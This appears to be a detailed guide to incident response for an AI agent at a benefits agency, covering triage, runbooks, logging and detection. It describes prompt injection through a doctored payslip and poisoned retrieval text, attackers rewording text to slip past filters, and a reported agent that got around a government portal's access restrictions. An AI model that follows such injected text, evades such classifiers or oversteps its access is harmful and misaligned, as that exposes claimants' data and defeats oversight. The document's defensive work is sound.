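FISMA requires agencies to tell Congress about a "major incident," which OMB defines as one likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or foreign relations, or to public confidence or Americans' civil liberties, health or safety. A breach of personal information also qualifies if compromise of the data is likely to cause such harm. Incidents scored orange, red or black meet the definition. CISA suggests the "major incident" label to the agency when it scores an incident orange, but the agency decides whether to apply it. The agency's chief information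 officer, chief information security officer and the system's owners take part in the analysis, along with the senior privacy official if personal data is involved.

Under one part of the test, an agency must declare a major incident if someone accesses, copies, changes or deletes the personal information of 100,000 or more people without authorisation. Young wrote this rule for intruders and did not discuss agents. If an attacker steers the benefits agent into one stranger's file while its account could open 400,000, the attacker has arguably gained access to either one person's data or everyone's. Her memorandum defines unauthorised access as the act of gaining access without permission, which doesn't settle the question. It is safer to count the files the agent opened if reliable logs identify them, and otherwise to count every file it could have opened. Severity 3 on the agency's scale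 should therefore bring together the officials who decide whether to declare a major incident, without committing them to declaring one.

Parts of the test are becoming outdated. Young issued it for fiscal year 2025, but the White House list of OMB memoranda showed no replacement as of early July 2026. She referred agencies to NIST's incident-handling guide for judging impact, and less than three months later NIST (2025) published a revision that dropped the detailed handling advice. CISA's guidelines retain the older edition's scales for functional impact, information impact and recoverability, so agencies can still apply them.

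### Five hard cases

A blocked injection is the easiest of the five to classify. The filter rejected the payslip before the agent read it, so the event is a probe. But if a caseworker typed the attack into the agent, the event is an incident of improper use, because an authorised user broke the rules, even though no data was in danger.

People disagree about whether leaked system instructions count as an incident, because attackers often obtain them but seldom do much with them directly. If the agency would have released the benefits agent's instructions on request, nothing confidential has been lost and the agency can log the leak as a successful probe. If the instructions are confidential or contain a password, the leak is an incident. When a password leaks, the severity rating depends on what it gives access to, and changing it undoes the effect only if nobody has used it yet. Developers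 can avoid most of this disagreement by writing instructions as if they will leak.

Suppose the agency runs a public chat service, and someone posts a screenshot of an offensive reply. The event counts as "AI under attack" if an attacker provoked the reply through injection, and as a malfunction if the model produced it unprompted. The press office has the same work in both cases. A single insult rates severity 1 at most if the chat service cannot access personal files. The rating rises to 2 if the reply spread a false accusation about a named person, because the effect may be irreversible.

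One wrong letter can look like a clerical error. If it contains only a miscalculated payment, a corrected letter repairs most of the harm. If it discloses another claimant's income, it is a breach, whether the cause was an attack, a software fault or a careless caseworker. Disclosing one person's data rates 1, but the disclosure is irreversible, which raises the rating to 2. On the national scale it would probably rank green or lower. It could still be disastrous for the claimant whose data is disclosed, for example if the letter gives her new address to a violent former partner, and severity 3 would then be right. Young allows for this by assessing the risk to individuals separately from whether the incident is major. Handlers should also check whether the same payslip, or others like it, produced more such letters.

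Poisoned text in a retrieval index counts as an incident, not a near miss, even if staff find it before any search has retrieved it and nobody has been harmed. Someone has tampered with material on which the agent relies, and the next relevant search could deliver it to the model. The incident rates severity 1 if the logs show that no search returned the text. Without such logs, staff cannot rule out that the text was used, so they must base the provisional rating on the agent's reach.

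### Over-reporting and missed early signs

Some events will end up on the wrong side of the line, and the agency can choose which mistake it makes more often. Let p be the chance that an event is a real incident, F the cost of a needless investigation and M the cost of missing a real one. Investigating is worthwhile if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means that p must exceed

F / (F + M)

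If a needless investigation takes 2 hours of staff time and a missed incident takes 200, an event is worth investigating when the chance that it is an incident exceeds about 1%. Five successes among 1,000 hostile uploads is a rate of 0.5%, which is too low to justify investigating each upload separately. The chance is far above 1% when an upload is followed by a search that no caseworker requested. If the agent has access to every file, a missed incident might take 2,000 hours, which lowers the threshold to 0.1%. All 1,000 uploads would then warrant investigation, which would take 2,000 hours a month, or about a dozen people's work. Narrowing the agent's access usually costs less than hiring those people.

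Early signs of an attack can be wrongly dismissed, as happened recently on an ordinary network. In mid-to-late May 2026, staff first noticed suspicious activity on the Homeland Security Information Network, which supported World Cup matches in the United States. The Department of Homeland Security twice dismissed the intrusion as a false positive before it confirmed a breach (DiMolfetta, 2026, *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed*). Such delays can hold up everything that follows, since some legal deadlines start only when an agency decides what it is dealing with. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, is expected to find that the department was late in notifying Congress of this and other incidents, according to a person familiar with the review (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of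 DHS information network, other incidents*).

Young's memorandum offers a partial remedy by requiring agencies to report an event to CISA if 72 hours of investigation have not established its cause or whether it is malicious. The rule doesn't help when someone has confidently but wrongly closed the case. A plan can also require that a second similar alert on the same system reopen the first, and that a different person review both.

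Near misses should take less work to record than full incidents. At NIST's May workshop, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, presented the slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which similarly separate formal reports to an authority from the continuous exchange of knowledge for learning and prevention. The benefits agency could log each near miss in a few lines and review the log weekly for repeated wording, targets or upload accounts.

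A small event can matter more if it is linked to others. CISA may raise an incident's priority because it belongs to a larger campaign. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* that the agency revised its reporting form in November 2026, partly to help analysts find possible connections between attacks. A doctored payslip that achieved nothing at one agency may be the first sign of an attack that has already succeeded at another, so agencies have good reason to report unusual probes voluntarily and only log routine ones.

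## What the runbook contains and who may act on it

If an alarm at 2 a.m. shows that the benefits agent has opened a file no caseworker asked for, the person on duty has to find the account to disable and confirm that they have the authority to disable it. With a good runbook, they can do both within a minute or two. The runbook can be short, with longer lists attached, and the agency should keep a copy outside its own network in case an intruder locks staff out.

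| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Scope and triggers | Names the systems covered and the events that start the response |
| System inventory | Shows what the agent consists of, what it can reach and how to cut each connection |
| Contacts | Lists staff, deputies and suppliers, with numbers that work at night |
| Decision rights | Sets out who may take each action alone and who needs approval |
| Steps by incident type | Gives the first actions for, say, a hidden instruction or a stolen key |
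| Evidence list | Names the records to copy before anyone deletes or restarts anything |
| Notification list | Sets out whom to inform, and by when |
| Fallback service | Describes how staff serve the public without the agent |
| Conditions for restart | Lists the tests the agent must pass and who signs it back into service |
| Review | Gives the date of the next update and the person who owns it |

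This order suits the people who write the runbook, but someone who has just woken up needs the triggers, the decision rights and the first steps on page one. Each trigger should describe something that person can see, such as "The search account opened a file from outside the current case." A trigger like "The agent appears compromised" requires a judgement that nobody can make yet.

The contacts page also has to work for people outside the agency. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving affected third parties a way to report problems. At the benefits agency, the first person to notice a problem may be an applicant whose letter contains a stranger's income, and she will probably ring the ordinary helpline. Helpline staff therefore need to know what such a call might mean and whom to pass it to.

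### The inventory

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) asks organisations to list every model in production with its owner, data, risks and importance, and to list tools, connectors, data sources and memory modules. The inventory for the benefits agent has seven entries.

The first is the model and its exact version. Suppliers often sell a model under a general name that points to whichever version is newest, so the agency should record the precise identifier and the date it came into use. Without that record, responders can't reproduce the incident on the same version, or tell whether the agent's behaviour changed because someone attacked it or because the supplier replaced the model. The *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics tells staff to return to a previously validated version if an error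 followed an update, which they can only do if someone recorded which version that was.

System instructions need the same treatment, with a date and an author recorded for every change. If the line that forbids disclosing other claimants' records disappears, the team can then see within minutes whether a developer removed it last month or an intruder removed it last night. Without that history, they have to reconstruct the instructions from memory and may restart the agent with the line still missing.

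The inventory should show what each tool can read, change and send, and whether staff can undo its actions. An engineer without this inventory may disable the search tool and overlook the one that sends letters. Handlers also need it to set the provisional severity rating, and without it every incident starts at severity 3.

Credentials are the accounts, passwords and keys that the tools use. The runbook should list, for each one, where the software stores it, what else relies on it and how to revoke it. If the agent shares a key with the program that issues payments each night, revoking the key to stop the agent will also stop the payments. An engineer can also revoke too little, by disabling the main account while a forgotten copy of the key still works in a test system.

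The inventory should list every data source through which text reaches the model, such as the upload form, the case files and the retrieval index, and who can write to each. If the team removes a planted sentence from the index but doesn't know that the index rebuilds every Sunday from a shared folder, the next rebuild will restore the sentence. For memory stores, the inventory should show where the software saves the agent's notes, how long it keeps them and which sessions share them, or staff may miss some of them in the clean-up.

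The last entry covers suppliers, usually including some that don't appear on the invoice. The company that sold the agency its AI agent may rent the model from a second company and run it on a third company's servers. An engineer who has only the seller's phone number may spend the first hour talking to someone who has no logs and can't suspend anything.

An inventory goes out of date with the first software release after it is completed. Requiring an updated inventory for every release is more reliable than checking it once a year. To test the inventory, an engineer who didn't build the agent can try to switch off a test copy using only the inventory.

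### Who does what

An incident response at the benefits agency needs six people, each with a deputy. The incident lead runs the response, sets the severity rating and records decisions. The lead needs authority and a clear head more than knowledge of models. The model engineer knows the agent's instructions and tools, reads its records and carries out technical changes. The system owner is the manager accountable for the agent and the risks of running it.

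The privacy officer works out whose personal data the agent exposed and how that could hurt them. Counsel advises on legal duties and on which records the agency must keep. The service manager knows which claimants will suffer if the agent stops, and runs the fallback. In a small town hall, one person may do three of these jobs.

The system owner should not also be the incident lead, if the agency can avoid it. Owners have often argued for the system, and an incident reflects on them. In Virginia's template, the system owner activates the plan, classifies the incident and, with an incident leader, leads the investigation. One person with a stake in the result therefore decides how serious the incident is. An agency that uses the template could have the owner propose a rating and the incident lead confirm it.

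The Coalition for Secure AI divides responsibilities in more detail, using a matrix that lists who does each activity, who is accountable for it, who advises on it and who is only informed. For taking a model offline, the engineer does the work, the incident commander is accountable, legal and compliance staff advise, and communications staff are informed. Read literally, this requires the engineer to consult a lawyer before switching anything off, even in the middle of the night. The coalition tells organisations to adapt the matrix, and an agency should start by changing this entry so that counsel is informed of an emergency stop but does not need to advise on it beforehand.

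### Who may stop the agent at night

Each additional approval makes a quick stop less likely. Suppose each of three managers has a 70% chance of answering the phone within 15 minutes at night, independently of the others. If all three must agree, the chance of getting a decision in that time is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%

If any one of them may decide alone, it is

1 − 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 97%

A public holiday or a failed phone network can put every manager out of reach at once, so the safest rule gives authority to act to someone who is already awake. At the benefits agency, as soon as one of the runbook's triggers occurs, the engineer or security analyst on duty may disable any of the agent's accounts, or stop the agent altogether, without asking anyone first. They call the incident lead immediately afterwards.

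Like CISA, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) wants organisations to settle this in advance. On 30 November 2026 it began Countershift, a 90-day campaign to help them withstand faster, automated attacks. *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* (Caputo, 2026) reports that all 55 FBI field offices are taking part and that county governments and police departments can join, as well as companies. The first of the campaign's six parts, "defend at machine speed", includes deciding beforehand who can act in an emergency, according to *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices* (Constantin, 2026). Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's Cyber Division, said that organisations also have to decide which protections can take effect automatically and who can approve a response that might interrupt an essential service.

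The FBI's reason is speed. Like officials in Canada, Leatherman cited intrusions in which attackers gained privileged access in under three hours. Otto (2026) points out in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools* that the announcement did not say how common this was. Those intrusions were into ordinary networks, but the case for advance authority is, if anything, stronger for an agent, because an attacker who steers one can use the access it already has. The agent can open hundreds of files before a manager can respond.

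The list of decision rights should reflect Leatherman's distinction between stopping an attack and interrupting an essential service. The duty engineer can restart a stopped agent in the morning, with a few hours' delay. Stopping benefit payments could leave people without money for food, so someone who understands the consequences should make that decision. The benefits agency might divide the decisions as follows.

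| Action | Who may order it | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Disable an account used only by the agent, or stop the agent | Duty engineer or security analyst, alone | Incident lead hears at once |
| Hold outgoing letters | Duty engineer or security analyst, alone | Service manager hears before the morning post |
| Close the upload form | Incident lead | Service manager advises if reachable within 15 minutes |
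| Stop payments, or disable an account that payments rely on | Service manager or deputy | Incident lead advises |
| Delete the agent's notes or documents in the index | Incident lead | Model engineer copies them first |
| Restart the agent | System owner | Incident lead must agree |

The person on duty can apply such a table only if the inventory shows which systems depend on which. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos points out that the person who gets an alert at 2 a.m. at a small water utility may also have to work out what they can disconnect without cutting off the water.

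Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens told Zurier that a rural hospital or water utility may have only a handful of IT staff and no one watching alerts overnight. He argued that the federal government should help fund shared, round-the-clock monitoring. A small public body can also automate the first step of its response. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend writing a policy that pairs defined scenarios with intended responses, and using software to enforce it automatically. The benefits agency's software, for example, could cut off the search account whenever a session opens a second claimant's file.

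An automatic stop gives attackers a new way to take the agent out of service. An applicant could repeatedly upload a payslip designed to trigger the stop. The agency can limit the damage by having the software stop only the affected session at first, and the whole agent only if several sessions trigger the alarm. A good fallback also reduces what an attacker gains from stopping the agent.

People hesitate to use their authority if they expect blame for a false alarm. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told Zurier that warnings make some organisations uncomfortable because they may later have to answer for how they responded. A duty engineer has the same worry on a smaller scale. The runbook should state that nobody will be disciplined for stopping the agent in good faith after a listed trigger, even if the alarm proves false.

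### Serving the public while the agent is off

The duty engineer can act freely only if claimants can manage without the agent for a while. Caputo reports that the sixth part of Countershift, "operate through disruption", is for organisations to prepare workarounds that keep them running during an attack. For the benefits agency, the obvious workaround is for caseworkers to check applications themselves, as they did before the agency bought the agent.

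The service manager should work out beforehand how large a backlog a stop would create and how long it would take to clear. Suppose 400 applications arrive each working day and caseworkers can check 250 without the agent. The backlog then grows by 150 a day, reaching 750 after a five-day stop. If the agency can handle 450 a day once the agent returns, it can clear only 50 a day from the backlog and needs another 15 working days to finish, so the stop would affect claimants for about four weeks in total.

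The agency therefore needs a rule for which applications go first. The rule could put applicants without any income first, then those with a legal deadline that week. Order of arrival would be simpler, but it would make someone facing eviction wait behind people whose benefits don't change until next month. The agency must be able to identify who belongs in each group without the agent, so the application form should ask about income and legal deadlines.

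The upload form can usually stay open. The agency can accept and date each document so nobody misses a deadline, but keep it from the agent until the team has dealt with the attack. The agency should use a short website notice and a helpline script to tell applicants that their documents have arrived, that decisions will take longer and how to ask for urgent help. People who can't use the website need the phone line and the office counter more than usual during a stop, and the service manager may have to move staff there.

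Switching to another supplier's model is a poor fallback if the second model gets the same tools and reads the same documents, since attacks often carry over from one model to another. A reduced version of the agent that only checks applications for missing documents is safer.

Caseworkers under pressure may also improvise their own fallback. Virginia's template includes an example incident in which an employee copies a citizen's complaint, with name, address and case details, into a public chatbot to draft a reply. This is most likely when the official tool is off and the queue is long. The fallback plan should tell staff which tools they may use in the meantime, and managers should set targets that people can meet without the agent.

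### What the agency needs from its model supplier

Most public bodies rent their models, so part of every investigation happens on the provider's computers. The Coalition for Secure AI would make providers responsible for the model's robustness, the security of the servers it runs on and standard safeguards. Organisations using the model would handle prompts, filtering within the application, compliance and incident detection. This division makes sense for the doctored payslip, because the provider cannot know that a case file belongs to the wrong claimant. But it doesn't settle who does what when an incident involves both sides. In November 2026, NIST listed clarifying these responsibilities as future work, so for now an agency has to define them in its contract.

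The coalition recommends that contracts define incident roles for cloud services, model providers and the tools that connect them, but it doesn't suggest wording. Four contract terms matter most to a response team.

Access to logs comes first. The agency's own software can record everything it sends to the model and everything that comes back, but requests that an attacker sends straight to the supplier with a stolen key appear only in the supplier's logs. The contract should set a deadline in hours for handing over those logs in an emergency. It should also require the supplier to keep them for many months, because a planted sentence can stay in an index that long. If a supplier won't agree, the agency has to assume after every key theft that the thief used the key for everything it allowed.

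A new model version may resist attacks better but react differently to the agency's instructions, and either change makes earlier test results unreliable. The agency could therefore ask for 30 days' notice of model changes and the right to stay on the old version during that time. An exception for urgent security fixes is reasonable, so that the supplier doesn't have to wait a month to block a known attack, but the supplier should tell the agency on the day it makes the change. The notice requirement should also cover the supplier's filters, because a relaxed filter can matter as much as a new version.

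The supplier's emergency contacts need to be people who can suspend a key or preserve a log at any hour. A sales representative or a web form that promises a reply within two working days is useless at night. The supplier also needs the agency's night number, since the supplier may be the first to notice a stolen key. Calling both numbers twice a year will show whether they still work.

Terms for joint investigation should name a technical contact on each side, set deadlines for answering questions and state who may see claimants' data. They should also let the agency pass findings to the authorities and other public bodies without the supplier's permission. A supplier that uses subcontractors has to secure the same cooperation from them. Virginia's template, for example, sets the deadline for giving notice of a breach at a vendor "per contract terms" and state data law, so a contract with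 no deadline leaves a gap in the response plan.

A town council has little hope of negotiating all this with a large AI company, but it can buy through a state or national purchasing scheme that has more influence. Federal buyers may get standard wording for part of it. Executive Gov has reported that the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of many US agencies, sought comments on a draft clause for AI contracts on safeguarding data. A council that has to accept standard terms can still keep its own complete logs, give the agent fewer tools and use a separate key for each system, so that revoking one key has little effect on the other systems.

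### Four templates and their gaps

An agency can start from CISA's federal incident-response playbooks, which were published in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. They guide civilian agencies through each phase of an incident, provide a long checklist, and explain how agencies and CISA work together. They apply to confirmed malicious activity where an agency has declared a major incident or can't yet reasonably rule one out. A single letter containing a stranger's income might not meet that threshold. The playbooks also lack steps for handling an AI agent that follows a hidden instruction.

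The Coalition for Secure AI's framework addresses the problem much more directly. It includes workflows for prompt injection, poisoned memory and poisoned retrieval indexes, some in a format that security software can run automatically. The workflows need checking before use. In the sample workflow for prompt injection, staff suspend the session if a user typed the attack and disable the agent if the attack is in its configuration. If the attack came from retrieved material, the workflow only re-scores or filters that material before alerting the security team. The doctored payslip would most likely count as retrieved material, and the agent would keep its access to case files in the meantime. The framework's general advice to disable an agent's tools suits the benefits agency better. Its role matrix has no column for a privacy officer or a service manager, and its recovery plan mentions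 "alternative system activation" without describing how an organisation would serve people during recovery.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its list of common web application weaknesses, has a response guide for generative AI. The guide is for security teams in all kinds of organisations, so it is useful for technical preparation but can't settle an agency's legal duties, the authority of its night staff or the order in which claimants get help.

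Virginia wrote its template for state agencies, and it's the easiest of the four to fill in. It allows one hour for the immediate response, four hours for assessment and containment, five business days for the investigation, ten for corrective action and twenty for the final review. It includes a draft letter to the people affected. Any employee can report an incident, and the instructions are to save screenshots and logs and delete nothing.

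The template devotes little space to attacks. Its four example incidents are an employee's use of an unapproved chatbot, an inaccurate risk score, a breach at a vendor and the reuse of personal data without notice. None involves an outsider manipulating the agency's own system. The template has no inventory and names no deputy for the system owner, who is meant to stop a harmful system. Staff revoke credentials in the four-hour stage, which may be too late if an attacker needs less than three hours. The template has no plan for serving the public while a system is stopped, apart from a manual review of wrongly flagged applications in one example.

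The template's severity levels also run in the opposite direction to the benefits agency's scale, with Level 1 as the worst, and they can be hard to apply. Level 1 includes significantly inaccurate automated decisions that affect citizens' benefits, yet the template gives Level 2 to an example in which an AI system wrongly flags 50 legitimate benefit applications and delays them. An agency should try its own criteria on a few invented cases to see whether two people reach the same rating.

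A practical runbook for the benefits agency would start with Virginia's roles and deadlines and add the coalition's technical steps. A federal agency would follow the federal playbooks for coordinating with CISA. The agency would still have to supply its own inventory, night authority and fallback.

### NIST's profile and control overlays

NIST is working on two further aids, neither of which is a runbook. The first is a community profile, which applies the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework to a shared concern. NIST released a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (the Cyber AI Profile) in December 2025, allowed 45 days for comments and planned a fuller public draft for 2026. In April and May, it held three online working sessions on the profile's contents, technical depth and usability. In mid-November 2026, the project page still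 listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The page is now called *Cyber SI Profile*, following the federal switch to "super intelligence". The profile covers the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI and defences that use it, so only part of it will apply to a runbook for the benefits agent.

Control overlays are more specific. Federal agencies choose their safeguards from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay adapts a selection of those controls to a particular kind of system. NIST has proposed separate overlays for LLM assistants, predictive AI, single agents and multi-agent systems, and has published an annotated outline for predictive AI. The benefits agent would come under the single-agent overlay, or under the multi-agent one if its supplier divides the work among sub-agents. An agency can prepare for either by recording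 in its inventory which controls already apply to each tool, account and data source.

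## What to log and how to detect an attack

The runbook's triggers only work if the agency keeps the right records. The engineer who gets the alarm can see that the search account opened a file from outside the current case only if software recorded both the file and the case. Nobody can recreate that record afterwards, because the model may respond differently to the same text.

### One tool call in three logs

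Suppose that at 10:42 a caseworker asks the benefits agent to check claim 1047. The applicant's payslip contains a hidden instruction, and the agent's search tool opens claim 2210, which belongs to an unrelated person.

The web server logs the caseworker's network address, the time, the page requested, a success code and the size of the reply. A harmless check would produce the same kind of entry. The database log also shows that the agent's account opened claim 2210 and had permission to do so, but that account opens hundreds of files a day for all the caseworkers. Neither log connects claim 2210 with a request about claim 1047 or contains the hidden line. Handlers need a third log to reconstruct what happened, and the agent's software has to write it.

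| Record | For this tool call | What handlers can establish from it |
|---|---|---|
| Full text the model saw | Instructions, request, payslip text and search results, in order | Whether planted text preceded the search |
| Identifier and hash of each document | The payslip's file number and digital fingerprint | Which upload contained the line, and whether anyone has replaced it since |
| Model and instruction versions | The exact model, and the instructions as of that day | Whether a recent change played a part |
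| Tool call, arguments and result | A search for claim 2210, which returned one file | What data the agent obtained |
| Identity | The caseworker's account and the agent's own | On whose behalf the agent acted |
| Permission and approval | The rule that allowed the search, and any human approval | Why the software let it happen |
| Memory writes | A note saved at 10:43 | Whether the instruction could return in a later session |
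| Raw output | The draft letter before anyone edited it | Whether the stranger's details reached the letter |

Each entry also needs an accurate time and a session number, so that handlers can put the entries together.

HITRUST, an organisation that certifies security programmes, requires logs to include the exact input and output, the time, the user account, the origin of the request and the model version. These logs would capture the text of a tool call, because the model wrote it, but they wouldn't show whether the tool ran or who approved the call. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's list covers those points too, as it includes every tool call with its parameters and result, any human approval, and changes to permissions or connected tools.

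The identity record needs both the user's account and the agent's. Goli (2026) warns in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* that shared service accounts and borrowed user credentials make it difficult to attribute an agent's actions. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) describes a project to link users to the agents that act for them, and each agent action to an identity. Goli also wants separate software, rather than the model, to decide whether an action is allowed and to record the decision. If someone asks the model why it opened claim 2210, the answer is only more generated text, which the hidden instruction may also have influenced.

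Each run of the model mostly repeats the text of the run before, so the agency can store the full text in less space by logging the starting text once and then each addition in order. It can rebuild any step from those entries. If a session starts with 10,000 words and each of the next 19 runs adds 1,000, the model reads 390,000 words, but only 29,000 of them are new. The log must also show when the software shortened older text to make room, or the rebuilt version will be wrong.

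An agency with several LLM systems can avoid designing a separate log for each one. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a thin recording layer that works with different systems.

### How long to keep the logs

US federal agencies have had new logging rules since 22 May 2026. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) replaced a 2021 memorandum that made agencies keep vast quantities of logs without a clear use for them. Agencies must now keep logs searchable for at least six months, so that analysts can use them immediately, and retrievable for a year, which allows time to fetch them from an archive. The rules also cover systems that other organisations run on an agency's behalf, but not national security systems.

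OMB requires logs that let staff determine who performed an operation, which data someone opened, changed or destroyed, how much data an incident affected and how the attacker got in. It does not specify the exact fields. If the attack came through a doctored payslip, staff can hardly determine how the attacker got in without the text the model read.

On 20 August, CISA published its Logging Reference Architecture, a guide to meeting these rules. According to Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, the guide tells agencies to log user prompts, system instructions, model outputs, agents' decisions and actions, and the model's origins and versions. Barmettler works for Swish, a contractor that sells assessments of agencies' readiness for the new rules. Agencies had to submit their logging plans by 18 November, according to Edwards (2026),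 in *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*. CISA also encourages state and local governments to measure their own logging against the guide.

Federal agencies have 320 days from the guide's publication, until early July 2027, to reach the third of four maturity levels. That level requires only three months of searchable logs, so, as Barmettler points out, an agency can reach it on time and still break the six-month rule.

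Keeping logs for a long time is useful because organisations often learn of an intrusion late. Goli recounts that an OpenAI agent got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026 and opened non-public files. Services Australia, which administers benefits and health payments, was told on 10 September, 84 days later. An agency that deleted its logs after 60 days would no longer have had any from the day of the intrusion.

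An agency should also check its cloud settings. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* tells administrators to turn on logging of prompts and responses, and recommends keeping logs ready for analysis for 90 to 180 days. Even a year may be too short for a retrieval index, because a planted sentence can remain there after the record of who added it has been deleted. The agency should keep that record for as long as the document stays in the index.

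### Protecting the logs from tampering

An intruder who can edit the logs can erase the record of the search for claim 2210. OMB's second maturity level requires agencies to encrypt stored logs. The third also requires them to encrypt logs in transit and hash them regularly to check for changes. The fourth requires them to give staff access only when needed and to get two approvals before disposing of old logs.

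A hash is a short value that software computes from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data gives a different value. To protect the order of the entries as well as their content, the software can include the previous hash in each new one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

H is the hashing function, hᵢ is the hash for entry i, and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash for the previous entry. If someone deletes or edits entry 500, the hashes from that point on no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute them, so the software should copy the latest hash every few minutes to a separate system that neither the agent nor its administrators can change. The chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

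Logs can also be useless even when they are intact. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports CISA's warning that data may arrive too late, have unreliable timestamps or have lost its detail in a summary. The benefits agency could test for these problems monthly by asking an engineer to reconstruct a tool call from one old session using only the logs.

### Personal data in the prompts

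Full logging duplicates an applicant's medical letter from the case file in the prompt log, where security analysts can read it and a thief can steal it. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits what federal agencies may keep about a person in records that staff look up by name or number. A prompt log searchable by claim number could fall under the Act. OMB required CISA's guide to address how agencies can avoid unlawfully capturing data in logs and protect sensitive entries.

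Records law, however, restricts what agencies may delete. The National Archives and Records Administration's (NARA) *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains when prompts, outputs and logs become federal records. An audit trail that stays in an AI system isn't a record, but it becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it and uses it in an investigation. The agency may then delete it only under a NARA-approved schedule. The runbook should therefore include a step to suspend automatic deletion for the affected sessions as soon as handlers open an incident.

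Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, object that agencies that don't record their AI interactions effectively shield their decisions from oversight. Their concern applies to the benefits agency because a claimant who appeals a refusal may need to know what the agent read. The log could help her win the appeal, but it also exposes her medical history to analysts. NARA's guidance covers only records law, not privacy, so the agency's privacy officer, counsel and records officer have to agree on a retention period.

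Organisations can reduce the conflict by logging less. Data443, a company that sells software for controlling AI agents, argues that they should record details of each decision and a hash of the prompt, but not its text, to avoid creating a second store of sensitive data. Where full prompts are too sensitive to log, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also accepts either a redacted copy or a hash with the time, user and model.

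The argument for logging the full text is that investigators often can't recover it any other way. The Coalition for Secure AI wants organisations to preserve raw outputs because a model generally won't produce exactly the same output twice from the same input. A hash can confirm that a payslip in the case file is the one the agent read, but handlers can't use a hash to recover a web page that the attacker has since changed. They also can't use it to find similar attacks, because a single extra space changes the hash. Redaction may remove evidence too. If the software masks every address, it also masks the one where the attacker wanted the letter sent.

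The argument for full logging is stronger for an agent that reads outside documents and can open personal files than for a chatbot that only answers questions about office hours, which could manage with much less. The agency can limit the privacy risk by keeping two logs. Analysts would use the first daily, and it would contain times, identities, tool calls and document numbers. The second would contain the full text in a separate encrypted store, which handlers would open only for a recorded reason. If the text came from a document already in the case file, the agency can store a reference and a hash instead of a copy, provided it keeps that file unchanged and can repeat the text extraction.

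### Classifiers and the base rate

An injection classifier is a program, often a small language model, trained on examples of attacks and ordinary text. It gives each message or document a score, and the software raises an alert if the score is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent text. For example, it might flag an applicant's normal request, "Please ignore my last letter and use these bank details", because the wording resembles an attack.

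Attackers can also reword their text until the score drops, which is how Nasr and colleagues got past all four filters they tested. An agency needs to know how often the filter flags harmless text as well as how often attacks succeed.

Even a very good classifier can overwhelm the people who read its alerts. Suppose a national benefits service's public chat agent receives a million messages a day, 100 of them attacks. The classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages.

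| | Attacks | Ordinary messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are real, or about 0.94%. In general, if a share b of messages are attacks, the detector catches a share c of them and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of alerts that are real is

bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

Since b is tiny here, the result depends mostly on f. Catching every attack would add only five real alerts a day. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 ordinary messages.

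Checking every alert at five minutes each would take 841 hours a day, the work of about 105 people. The chance that each alert is real is also just under the 1% at which an investigation was worthwhile in the earlier example. Automatically blocking every flagged message would save staff time but reject one legitimate message in a hundred.

At a small agency that receives 400 uploads a day, the same detector produces about four false alerts, and one person can read them all. Instead of reviewing each high score, the national service should log the scores and look for patterns, such as a hundred high scores from one account in an hour. AWS also suggests searching the logs of model calls for suspicious wording and using their timestamps to spot coordinated attempts.

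### Alerts on what the agent tries to do

**Rules on tool use** can raise an alert when an agent attempts something forbidden. Ordinary use seldom causes such attempts, so they are more useful to flag than messages that look like attacks, most of which lead nowhere. At the national service, a rule could raise an alert whenever the agent tries to open a record that doesn't belong to the person logged in.

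Suppose 10 of the day's 100 attacks get the agent to attempt a forbidden search, and the rule also fires wrongly once per 100,000 ordinary messages, for example when a mother asks about her son's claim. That makes about 10 real alerts and 10 false ones, which two people could check in a morning. The service gets no alert for the other 90 attacks, but those didn't lead to a forbidden search.

The rule should cover attempts that the database refuses. An attacker who revises the text after each failure may cause several refused searches before one succeeds, which gives the agency time to act. The rule should not also require a high classifier score before alerting anyone, because the classifier has probably missed an attack that has steered the agent.

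Rules fail when the agent is allowed to take the harmful action. For example, a planted sentence can make the agent understate an applicant's income without running a forbidden search. Goli also points out that several permitted steps can combine into a result nobody intended. To apply the rule, the software needs the identity of the person whose record the session concerns, so developers have to pass that information along from the start.

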